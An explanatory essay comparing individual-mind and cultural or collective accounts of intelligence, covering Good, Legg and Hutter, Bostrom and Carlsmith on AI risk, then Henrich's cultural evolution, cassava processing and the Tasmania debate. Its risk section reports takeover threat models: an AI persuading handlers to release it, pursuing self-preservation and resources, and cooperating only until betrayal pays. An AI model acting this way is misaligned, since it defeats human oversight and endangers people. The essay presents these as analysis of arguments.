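# Collective, cultural and situated accounts of intelligence and what they imply for AI

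## What are these accounts arguing against?

Collective, cultural and situated accounts of intelligence trace intelligent behaviour to something larger than one mind: a culture, an institution, a set of tools, an environment or a social position. They come from anthropology, psychology, cognitive science and philosophy. Their proponents object to the individual-mind picture, which is common in artificial intelligence (AI) research and in the debate over AI's dangers. In this picture, intelligence is a property of one agent, a system that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of goals. An observer can compare agents by how much intelligence they have, and a designer can raise an agent's intelligence by improving that agent. People who discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most or all intellectual tasks at least as well as people, usually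 assume this picture. Many people who discuss superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human performance in nearly every intellectual field, assume it too.

The rival accounts disagree about what the picture leaves out. Cultural accounts hold that people owe most of their abilities to knowledge accumulated over generations, which no individual could have invented alone. Collective accounts treat the group as the problem solver, so its size and the links between its members matter as well as each member's talent. Situated accounts hold that thinking depends on its setting, tools and activity, and that the system carrying out a computation may be a crew together with its instruments. Ecological accounts judge a way of deciding by how well it fits the environment in which someone uses it, so the same method can do well in one place and badly in another. Feminist accounts argue that every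 knower has a body and a social position, including anyone who claims a neutral or "general" view.

### The individual-mind picture in its own texts

In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines, once built, would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists the passage in a timeline of early arguments about the dangers of AI. Later writers repeat the version of the argument that the British statistician Irving John Good gave in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

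Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the "last invention" people would have to make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

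He treated intelligence as a quantity in a single machine that could be increased by spending more on that machine. He borrowed an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested valuing the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much. He added that the value could be negative, since the human race might become redundant. Some people saw no point in building a machine with human intelligence when human brains are easier to produce through reproduction. He replied that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary ability at all, twice the money would probably buy ultraintelligence.

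Good did give other people a role. He expected an instructor to teach the machine much as one teaches a child, and he thought that until the machine arrived, the best intellectual work might come from people and machines in close partnership. After that, machines would do all the designing. But his definition compares the machine with one person at a time. Collective accounts most strongly challenge his assumption, for which he gave no separate argument, that outdoing any single designer is enough to outdo the community of people who design machines.

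Good also left "intellectual activities" undefined. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would cover people, dogs, robots and programs without bodies. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they looked for what psychologists' definitions had in common. They examined more than 70 definitions, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). They settled on "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned this sentence into a mathematical measure.

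In Legg and Hutter's set-up, an agent sends actions to an environment, which returns an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's current situation is. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Since the environment determines what earns reward, a new environment amounts to a new task. In their example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, guessing none or two may be better, and an intelligent player will notice the bias after some rounds and switch. Legg and Hutter want to measure this ability to adapt and learn quickly, over as many kinds of task as possible.

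The framework measures intelligence on an absolute scale because an IQ score only places a person relative to a group, which is of little use when one machine may outperform another by many orders of magnitude. It doesn't list the capacities that make an agent intelligent, so reasoning, planning and memory count only through their effect on success. It also doesn't specify what happens inside the agent, and it allows a company or a ship's crew to be treated as a single agent.

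Legg and Hutter nonetheless place culture outside the agent. They discuss a definition by the psychologist Anne Anastasi that ties intelligence to survival and advancement within a particular culture, and comment that culture is naturally part of the agent's environment. Another definition they discuss, from 1921, counts "knowledge possessed" as intelligence. They ask whether a library would then be intelligent, and answer that knowledge is not enough, because the agent must be able to use it for some purpose. In a shorter paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they acknowledge that some researchers would object to their definition.

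The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea into the debate on risk. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the best human brains in almost all fields, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. It might run on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community because "they are not intellects" and do worse than one human brain at many things. The scientific community can't hold a real-time conversation, for example. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explained that they lacked integration, and in later work he allowed for a collective form of superintelligence.

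Bostrom (2009) took culture into account in his short essay *Superintelligence*. He recommended improving "collective intelligence" through scientific journals, peer review, patents and better tools for collaboration, and counted notepads and spreadsheets as aids that raise a person's effective intelligence. But he treated brains as the prior cause, responsible for complex social organisation and the accumulation of technical and scientific advances, and held that human brain power is arguably the chief limit on how fast civilisation develops. Many of the rival accounts would reverse that causal order or deny that there is one.

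### The risk argument in five premises

Writers on AI risk state their argument in several ways. The version that leans most openly on the individual-mind picture has five premises:

1. Intelligence belongs to a single system, and improving the system raises it.
2. AI can greatly exceed people in intelligence, perhaps quickly, by improving itself.
3. More intelligence brings more power over the world.
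4. Such a system may have goals that conflict with human goals.
5. People could therefore lose control.

Premise 1 comes from the definitions above. Premise 2 is Good's explosion. Bostrom described a mechanism for it in 2009, in which a "seed AI" writes a smarter version of itself, which then does the same. Each cycle is faster than the one before, so the whole process might take weeks or hours. He pointed out that machines have advantages over brains, since an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one and each copy of a program can start with all the knowledge its predecessors accumulated. Premise 2 includes the word "perhaps" because Bostrom also allowed for a gradual transition involving many systems.

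Premise 3 rests on an analogy with human history and a direct argument about what a very capable system could do. The Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a summary of Bostrom's book, attributes humans' dominant position to their cleverer brains. It compares humanity's future under a superintelligence with the situation of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. The direct argument comes from Bostrom, who suggested in 2003 that such a system could develop advanced weapons and manufacturing methods, and that even on an isolated computer with only a text interface, it might persuade its handlers to let it out.

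The main source for premise 4 is Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A search for effective plans can serve any goal, including counting the grains of sand on an island. Bostrom concluded that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, and named this the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is about what is possible, not about which goals a real system is likely to have or how hard it would be to give a system the goals its designers want.

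Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, explains why a goal that looks harmless could still lead to conflict. Agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate ones: to stay in existence, keep their present goals, think better, improve their technology and acquire resources. He noted exceptions, some of which concern an agent's social situation. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own, and one that competes with others of similar power may not benefit from expanding.

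Premise 5 is partly a conclusion, and it follows only if nobody can stop or correct the system in time. Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose only aim is to calculate more digits of pi. It cooperates with people while doing so yields more digits, and turns on them once it expects that destroying them would yield more. Its makers could have learned little about this later behaviour from its earlier cooperation.

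Other formulations divide the ground differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) splits the argument into four parts: capability, misalignment (AI goals that diverge from human goals), power-seeking and consequences. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used six premises about the period up to 2070:

- Building sufficiently powerful and agentic systems becomes possible and affordable.
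- There are strong incentives to build them.
- Systems with the right goals prove much harder to build than systems with the wrong goals that are still superficially attractive to deploy.
- Some of the latter seek power over people in high-impact ways.
- The problem grows until humanity has lost power altogether.
- That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe.

In that 2021 report, Carlsmith estimated a roughly 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. His premises concern how powerful and agentic a system is, and do not require intelligence to be a single quantity inside it. An objection to premise 1 in the list of five may therefore not affect his version of the argument, unless it also shows that such systems are infeasible or would not seek power.

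### Language models and agents

Good and Bostrom wrote the works above before the current kind of AI system existed. Most of today's leading systems are built around a language model, a neural network that developers train to predict text. A neural network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. In training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. This process repeats over an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. To produce text, the model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text so far and runs again.

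Developers then usually train the model further to give answers that human raters prefer and to do tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests.

A model at this stage takes in text and puts out text. It becomes an agent when developers place it in a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. Suppose a user asks the agent to find and fix a bug in a program. The model writes a request to run a command, the harness runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model uses that result to write its next request. This loop continues until the model writes that the job is finished or the harness reaches a limit.

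This fits Legg and Hutter's scheme fairly well, with commands as actions and results as observations. One difference is that a person gives the goal in words, whereas Legg and Hutter used a reward signal because they did not want to assume that a machine could understand instructions. A harness also makes it harder to say where the agent ends. The same model can do quite different things with different tools, so the agent could be the model, the model with its harness, or both together with the person giving the instructions.

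### Origins, definitions and current systems

Arguments about collective, cultural and situated intelligence often conflate three questions. The first is where human ability came from. The second is what intelligence is and what sort of thing can have it. The third is whether current AI systems are minds in their own right or a means of reaching what people already know.

Accepting one of these answers does not commit a reader to the others. Someone who is convinced that culture made people capable can still hold, with Legg and Hutter, that culture was the environment and that the intelligence is now in the person who grew up in it. She could say the same of a language model, which learned from a great deal of human culture. Someone else might locate intelligence in groups and their instruments, and regard AI agents as good members of such groups. And a person who sees today's language models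 as elaborate libraries can still expect some other design to meet Good's definition one day, since Good's argument did not depend on language models.

The three claims also bear on different premises. The claim about history matters most for premise 3, because the comparison with gorillas assumes that cleverer individual brains explain human dominance. If accumulated culture explains it instead, the analogy has to be revised, but the direct argument from weapons and persuasion still needs a separate answer. The claim about history also matters for premise 2, to the extent that progress in AI is the work of a research community. The claim about the concept bears on premise 1. The claim about current systems affects how soon premises 2 and 4 might apply to a real system, but a finding about this year's models would not settle what a later machine could do.

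## How does culture make people more capable than their brains alone?

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people survive because they inherit cumulative culture, the knowledge that earlier generations built up. He says human brains are poor at working out how to survive from scratch, and he rejects the assumption behind the gorilla comparison, that cleverer brains explain human dominance.

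Some of Henrich's evidence comes from European explorers who became stranded far from home. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), they usually starved to death even though food was plentiful. Henrich points out in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* that local people had lived in the same places for thousands of years without trouble. The explorers had normal brains and every reason to think hard, but they didn't know how to find food or make suitable clothes there. Their stories show that general cleverness doesn't quickly replace local knowledge. But these were small parties under stress with little time to learn, so the stories don't show that it never could.

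### How a practice improves when nobody understands it

Henrich's mechanism starts with learners choosing whom to copy. Even young children prefer to learn from healthier, more successful people. Since a learner can't tell which habits made someone successful, she copies many of them together, including recipes. Her copy will differ a little from the original, because she tries something new or makes a mistake. Most changes to a good practice make it worse, but occasionally one makes it better. The people who use the better version then do well and attract imitators. Their families may also have more surviving children, and their group may grow at the expense of its neighbours. Henrich thinks even a tiny advantage can spread this way, though it might take a thousand years.

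Nobody in this process has to know why the practice works, and researchers call such a practice causally opaque. Henrich's example is the bow of the Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania. The anthropologists Jacob Harris, Kim Hill and Rob Boyd asked Hadza men how their bows worked. The men had picked up some of the mechanics through use, but they didn't know how much the compression of the wood matters. They also couldn't say what would happen with a different wood, because they had only made the bow they had learned to make. Similarly, people whose food taboos protect them from poisons in seafood often say the taboos are their custom.

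In this account, culture also shaped human genes. Cooking partly digests food before people eat it, and humans have smaller stomachs and shorter colons than expected for a primate of their size. Human brains tripled in size over the last two million years, and Henrich thinks this happened because people with more room to store culture did better as it accumulated. He therefore sees the capacity for culture as "a specialized product of natural selection", not something that simply appeared once people were intelligent enough.

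This leaves a start-up problem, because a large brain uses a lot of energy and learning from others is useful only if they know something worth learning. Henrich's answer draws on mathematical models of when natural selection favours relying on genes, individual learning or social learning. If the environment changes slowly, genes can encode what an animal needs. If it changes very fast, the previous generation's knowledge is out of date and each animal has to learn for itself. Selection favours social learning when the rate of change is in between. Henrich argues that the climate began to fluctuate more about 2.5 million years ago, which favoured social learning in apes that already had free hands and perhaps lived in large groups. This is the most speculative part of his account, and he says that nobody is sure how large the groups were.

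### Cassava

Cassava, or manioc, is a root crop first domesticated in the Americas. Its cells store a compound called linamarin separately from the enzyme linamarase. Chewing or crushing the root mixes the two and releases cyanide. The poison keeps pests away, so the bitter, more toxic varieties grow well even in poor soil. *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*, a study of Tukanoan farmers in the north-west Amazon, suggests that they prefer the toxic varieties for their higher yields.

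The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* describes how the Tukanoans make bitter manioc root safe to eat. They scrape, grate and wash it, which separates the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink, but let the fibre and starch sit for two more days before baking and eating them. This works because grating breaks the root's cells open, so the cyanide forms before the meal, and washing, waiting and heating then remove it.

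In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, asked Henrich how anyone could find such a procedure by trial and error. One person working alone probably couldn't. Suppose a woman who has never seen the procedure tries the root, finds that it tastes unpleasant, and rinses it. It then tastes better and doesn't make her ill, so she concludes that rinsing is enough. But cyanide from badly processed cassava harms people slowly, and can eventually cause paralysis of the legs and goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland. By then she has little reason to blame a food she has eaten for years without apparent harm.

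She also has a good reason to skip steps. *Cassavas*, a post on the forum MetaFilter, quotes Henrich's estimate that Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day on detoxification. Every step she drops saves work immediately and seems to do no harm, so careful experimenting would lead her towards a more dangerous recipe. Henrich instead proposes that some households happened to process their cassava more thoroughly than others. Those households stayed healthier and had more children, and their neighbours copied them.

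Evidence from Africa supports him. When cassava arrived there from South America, people began to eat it without fully processing it, and many developed goitre and other signs of poisoning. Societies in the Americas that have relied on bitter cassava for thousands of years show no evidence of chronic cyanide poisoning. The plant and people's brains were much the same on both continents, but the inherited procedure was different. The American populations may also have evolved some resistance to cyanide after eating cassava for so long. No record survives of how the Amazonian procedure arose, so the story of the careful households is a reconstruction.

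Hugo Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, separate two claims that the cassava case is meant to support. The first is that a tradition can hold more ingenuity than any individual. The second, which they find much less intuitive, is that people are disposed to blindly copy traditions they don't understand. Cassava is better evidence for the first. Its bitterness gives a cook some guidance, and Henrich grants that people would have taken the early processing steps because they made sense. Tukanoan women also choose among varieties mainly by the food they want to make, so they clearly know the plant well.

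### Toddlers, apes and a wheel

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people are specialised for learning from others or simply have more general intelligence. If they are specialised, small children should already surpass apes at social tasks but do no better with objects. If they have more general intelligence, children should be ahead in both. The study compared 105 German children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans living in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Ten concerned space, quantities and causes, and six concerned communication, learning by watching, and understanding what someone else sees or intends.

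| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

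Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks overall, though the chimpanzees were far better with the stick. On the social tasks, the children scored about twice as high as either ape. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results favoured a social specialisation. But they noted that children also did better at three of the four tasks about causes, which didn't quite fit. An ability to understand hidden causes of any kind, including other people's thoughts, might therefore set humans apart.

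The primatologists de Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, objected that a human ran every test, which could put apes at a disadvantage, particularly in social tasks. They cited many studies in which apes learned well from other apes. Herrmann's team replied that the children had been shyer with unfamiliar people and objects than the apes were, and that shyness didn't predict social scores. The one earlier study to compare human and ape demonstrators directly found no difference. On the demonstration task, they explained that apes do learn from others but often prefer to solve a problem in their own way, while children tend to follow the method they have seen.

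A later result makes the tie on physical tasks harder to interpret. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored about as well as apes. Perhaps the tests are too coarse to detect differences in general ability. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, so a toddler who keeps up with them may still develop much more individual intelligence. The difference on social tasks is the stronger finding, and it matters more to Henrich's argument.

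Experimenters at the Catholic University of Lille tested the claim about causal opacity with a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which allowed 20,736 arrangements. Its speed depended on how easily it turned, which improved with the weights near the axle, and on how well it started, which improved with the centre of mass high and slightly forward. Shifting the centre of mass means moving some weights outward, so the fastest wheel has to balance the two.

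The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next student. After the attempts, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would win.

The wheels' average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first students to 146 for the fifth, close to the maximum of about 154. The students' understanding didn't improve, with an average test score of 4.6 out of ten at the start and 4.5 at the end. Guessing among the three possible answers would give 3.3, so the students did know something.

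In another 14 chains, students also wrote a theory of the wheel for the next student. Wheel speeds rose at about the same rate as in the chains without written theories. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, probably because the theory narrowed the range of wheels they tried.

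So a design can come close to its optimum even if the people improving it understand it no better than their predecessors did. But improvement was easier in this experiment than in cassava processing, because every student saw an exact speed immediately, whereas a cassava cook waits years for an ambiguous result. Also, no student made all 25 attempts alone, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a chain does better than one persistent person.

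### How much credit does individual reasoning deserve?

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives reasoning a much larger role. In his account of the "cognitive niche", natural selection made our ancestors better at planning, creative thinking and working out causes. These abilities produced better tools, which allowed people to spread over the world. He also thinks social life evolved together with intelligence and language. He and Henrich disagree about how much people's success depended on understanding their surroundings.

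Henrich's replies vary in strength. He told Patel that Neanderthals had larger brains than the people who replaced them, so those people may have been less able as individuals. But he also puts the correlation between brain size and IQ at only about 0.24, which makes brain size a poor guide to reasoning ability. He also notes that hunters in foraging societies are at their best between 36 and 40, long after their physical peak, because hunting takes so much knowledge. This is good evidence that knowledge matters more than speed and eyesight, but it doesn't show how much a hunter learned from his elders and how much he worked out for himself in twenty years of tracking.

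The wheel experiment counts against any version of Pinker's view in which good technology requires good causal theories. It also gives him some support, because the students concentrated on arrangements that were likely to work rather than searching at random, and this surely sped up the improvement.

Culture may also have made individuals cleverer. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared two species kept in similar conditions in zoos. Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones. This fits the idea that a species with more chances to learn from others also evolves better individual learning. If the same happened in human evolution, there may be no simple answer to whether culture or intelligence came first.

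The psychologist Liane Gabora (2013), in *An Evolutionary Framework for Cultural Change*, objects to treating culture as a process of selection. Natural selection can explain change in living things because they don't pass on most of the changes they acquire during their lives. An animal that loses its tail, for example, still has young with tails. In culture, acquired changes can be passed on, so once someone put a handle on a cup, later cups could have handles. People also rework ideas as they think, and Gabora argues that this fast, deliberate change overwhelms the slow effect of selection among variants. In her view, theorists who concentrate on copying errors and on whom people imitate leave out the creative thought that produces anything new.

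Henrich emphasizes mistakes, but his mechanism doesn't require them, since people can copy a successful recipe whether its inventor reasoned her way to it or found it by botching an old one. He can also reply that upbringing steers creativity. He cites patent data in which people whose parent of the same sex held a patent in a narrow field, such as synthetic adhesives, were nine times as likely to patent in that field. Gabora could accept this evidence, since it shows where inventors direct their effort. Her objection doesn't rule out cumulative culture but gives inventors more of the credit for it.

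According to Jansson (2026) in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, Cecilia Heyes, another psychologist, argues that many strategies for social learning are "cognitive gadgets". In her view, children assemble them from general learning abilities through experience with other people, so culture supplies some of the skills people use to learn from others. This contradicts Henrich's claim that natural selection produced those skills, but if anything it makes culture more important.

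The tests on toddlers don't show which explanation is right. At two and a half, the children had been talking for about a year and had always lived among people who taught them things, so they may have learned the skills. But the apes had also grown up in close contact with humans and didn't develop the same skills. Something inborn must differ between the species, even if it is only a stronger interest in other people or a better general ability to learn.

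### Beyond human learners

The evidence makes it hard to credit human dominance to the problem-solving power of individual brains. But chimpanzees who live among people do not inherit human culture, so a difference between brains still mattered, perhaps mostly because it allowed humans to accumulate culture. The implications of the gorilla comparison for AI therefore depend on whether machines can use human culture and add to it.

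Henrich's history also leaves open how far a reasoner who already has that culture could get today. A chemist with a cyanide test could measure the poison after each step of cassava processing and find out within days which steps matter. She would rely on a test and chemistry developed by earlier generations, but she wouldn't need further generations of careful households. Cultural evolution was slow in Henrich's examples largely because people had no way to measure what was harming them.

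Heyes's disagreement with Henrich matters for building AI. If social learning develops from general learning and the right experience, a machine might acquire it through training. If it depends on specialised mechanisms that took millions of years to evolve, engineers might have to identify those mechanisms and build them.

When Patel asked him directly about AI, Henrich said he had no strong opinions. Patel argued that AI systems could copy all their knowledge and exchange it instantly, in populations of any size. Henrich agreed that AI had "great potential for expanding the collective brain", his term for a population that innovates as a group because its members learn from one another. He was most interested in AI helping groups of people, who have the advantage of caring about what they want to invent.

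Henrich's doubts came from how cultures change. Many innovations began as copying mistakes or chance meetings, and wars, epidemics and bad weather have repeatedly forced societies to change. A population of near-identical AI systems that copy one another perfectly might have too little of this variation, and might keep a way of working that no longer suits its circumstances ten years later. Patel suggested people could run many different AI organisations and copy the successful ones. Henrich thought keeping many variants could solve the problem of copying too exactly.

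## Does a larger, better-connected group know more?

If people owe most of their abilities to accumulated culture, some populations may accumulate more of it than others even when their members are equally clever. Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics explain such differences with the collective-brain hypothesis. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) argues that innovation depends on the size of a population, how closely its members are in touch, how faithfully they pass on what they know, and how much they differ in knowledge and ways of thinking.

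The argument starts from the observation that most inventions recombine things people already know. Calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection each had more than one independent inventor, which suggests that the ideas behind them were already in circulation. Someone in a large network comes across more ideas, so the same person will seem more creative in a large network than in a small one. A large population is also less likely to lose a rare skill through the deaths of the few people who have it before they teach anyone.

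### A model of gaining and losing skill

The mathematical argument that group size matters is older. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, imagined a population learning a skill such as making fishing nets. In each generation, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Copying is difficult, so most learners end up worse than she is, but a few make a lucky mistake or try something that works, and end up better. The next generation then copies the best of them.

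The model uses these quantities:

- N is the number of people who learn from one another.
- z̄ is their average skill, and Δz̄ is its change from one generation to the next.
- α is how far the most common result of copying falls below the expert's skill.
- β is how widely learners' results vary.
- ε is a mathematical constant, about 0.577.

Henrich assumed that learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. When skills follow this curve, the best of N people is on average β ln N above the population's average, where ln is the natural logarithm. If everyone could copy the best person perfectly, average skill would rise by that amount in one generation. But the most common copy falls short by α. The average copy is a little better than the most common one, because the long tail pulls the average up by εβ, so imperfect copying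 costs α − εβ. Subtracting this cost from the gain gives Henrich's formula:

Δz̄ = β ln N − (α − εβ) = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Skill improves when the result is positive and declines when it is negative. Setting it to zero gives the smallest population that can maintain the skill:

N* = e^(α/β − ε)

The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to copy relative to how much learners' results vary. The threshold is about 83 people when the ratio is 5 and about 1,670 when it is 8. The table shows the change in average skill per generation for two such skills, with β set to 1. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real skill.

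| People learning from one another | Easier skill (α = 5) | Harder skill (α = 8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | +3.9 | +0.9 |
| 1,670 | +3.0 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| 83 | 0.0 | −3.0 |

If a population of 4,000 learners shrinks to 1,000, the harder skill starts to decline, while the easier one keeps improving more slowly. A population can therefore lose some technologies and refine others at the same time. Someone may still occasionally reinvent a better net, but too few people learn from her for the improvement to last.

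Each additional learner adds less to the rate of improvement. Going from 100 learners to 1,000 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The number of people a skill requires rises exponentially with its difficulty, which is why the threshold is twenty times higher for the harder skill.

Individual ability also matters a lot in the formula. If better learners brought the ratio for the harder skill down from 8 to 5, 83 of them could maintain a skill that had previously required 1,670 people. The model therefore gives a rate at which group size and individual ability can substitute for each other.

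Variation helps too, as long as people sometimes improve on what they copy. If everyone copied perfectly, α and β would both be zero and skill would never change. This formalizes Henrich's worry about AI systems that copy one another exactly.

### What happened in Tasmania?

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania's technology. People first walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers. Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at that time. He left out children and older people, then halved the number because men and women did different work, which left about 800 people to learn any one skill.

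Some of the difference between the two toolkits arose after the separation. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then vanished from the record, while stone tools became smaller and finer. The model can account for both trends if stone tools were easier to copy than bone tools, without assuming that Tasmanians were less intelligent than other people.

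Other archaeologists have proposed that Tasmanians sensibly gave up things they didn't need in a cold, maritime climate. Henrich replies with the example of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, where people hunted similar animals in an even harsher climate. They had bows, fishing nets and sewn capes, and made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process with seven tools. Their population was at least twice that of the Tasmanians, and they kept in contact with larger groups to the north.

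In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) dispute accounts of what Tasmanians lost. They argue that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make. Making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and shell-bead necklaces, which are harder to make. If isolation had made people lose the most difficult skills first, these should have disappeared before bone points.

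Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that little in the theory depends on one example, and they left Tasmania for a separate paper. They did add that it is crucial to consider the whole set of skills a bone tool belongs to. Some of the lost tools were probably for making winter clothing, so the difficult skill may have been sewing clothes rather than shaping bone. This suggestion is reasonable, but it is inferred from the tools. Tasmanians may also never have had many of the other things missing from their toolkit. The island therefore illustrates the model well but is weak evidence for it.

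### Do people really copy the best?

Vaesen and colleagues also reject the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents. If they learned only from their parents, population size would not affect average skill.

Henrich had considered the case where learners copy the best person a share p of the time and their parents otherwise. His formula then becomes Δz̄ = p[−α + β(ε + ln N)], so skill changes more slowly, but the threshold population size stays the same.

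This result depends on children matching their parents on average. If copying a parent loses as much skill as copying an expert does, and learners copy the best person only half the time, the threshold for the easier skill rises on the same arithmetic from 83 people to about 7,000. Vaesen and colleagues therefore have a stronger point than Henrich's formula suggests, unless learning from parents is unusually reliable.

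The defenders have field evidence that people also learn from people other than their parents. The Aka, who forage in central Africa, report learning most skills from a parent of the same sex. But boys and young men also go to the best elephant hunters to learn hunting and to respected shamans to learn healing. Henrich and colleagues argue that children learn the basics at home and later copy someone else if that person is clearly better. People in a larger population are more likely to meet such a person.

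Vaesen's own earlier paper, *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), is also more favourable to the model. He tested the model under more conservative assumptions and concluded that it largely held up, with some qualifications. He was much more sceptical of a later model that used population growth to explain the spread of complex technology in the Stone Age.

The two sides also disagree about what happens when skill declines. Vaesen and colleagues describe a community whose catch falls from 100 fish a day to 90 because disease has killed some of its people. The community could practise more, trade more, or accept the smaller catch and keep its nets. Henrich's team answers that some technologies fail all at once. If people forget how to make bowstrings, their bows become useless, not 10% worse. Each description is plausible for some tools, so a smaller population won't necessarily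 end up with simpler technology.

The closest thing to a measurement of α and β comes from Bell's study of women in Tonga learning a new weaving technique. According to Henrich and colleagues, the women's skills followed a Gumbel distribution, and Bell's estimates suggested that the technique could easily decline if the teachers weren't skilled enough. Tongans had lost the technique after European contact and later began to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen.

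### Counting people and tools

Islands offer a natural test, because the sea limits how much people learn from outsiders. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the tools that ten island societies used to get food from the sea around the time of early European contact. Larger populations tended to have more kinds of tool, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. There were exceptions, such as Tikopia, which had 1,500 people and 22 kinds of tool, more than the 19 found in the Trobriand Islands, where 8,000 people lived.

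Ten societies make a small sample, but research on farmers and herders found a similar pattern. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* compared 40 groups. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in their total number of parts. The risk that food would run out didn't explain the differences.

Hunter-gatherers seem to be different. According to *Tool use as adaptation*, a study of early contact-period groups in North America found richer toolkits where the environment was riskier. Specialised tools may be worth the trouble when failing to catch an animal could mean starvation.

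Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that compared population size with at least one other explanation. Two, including Kline and Boyd's, supported the population hypothesis, and six didn't. They add that neither supporting study controlled for specialisation. Larger societies often have full-time smiths and carpenters, who can master difficult techniques because they have more time to practise. This division of labour could produce a correlation between population and tools even if Henrich's mechanism had no effect.

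Henrich and colleagues object to the count of six negative studies because three used the same or very similar data and one contained no empirical test. Their main objection is that N in the model is the number of people who share information, and a census of one tribe is a poor measure of this if its members regularly learn from their neighbours. The North American groups had a great deal of contact with one another.

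This is a fair point about the model, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a defender can explain away any negative result by saying the real network was larger. A rough measure of N is more likely to hide a true relationship than to create a false one, so the positive results deserve somewhat more weight than the negative ones. Better tests would replace such rough measures with data on who learns from whom.

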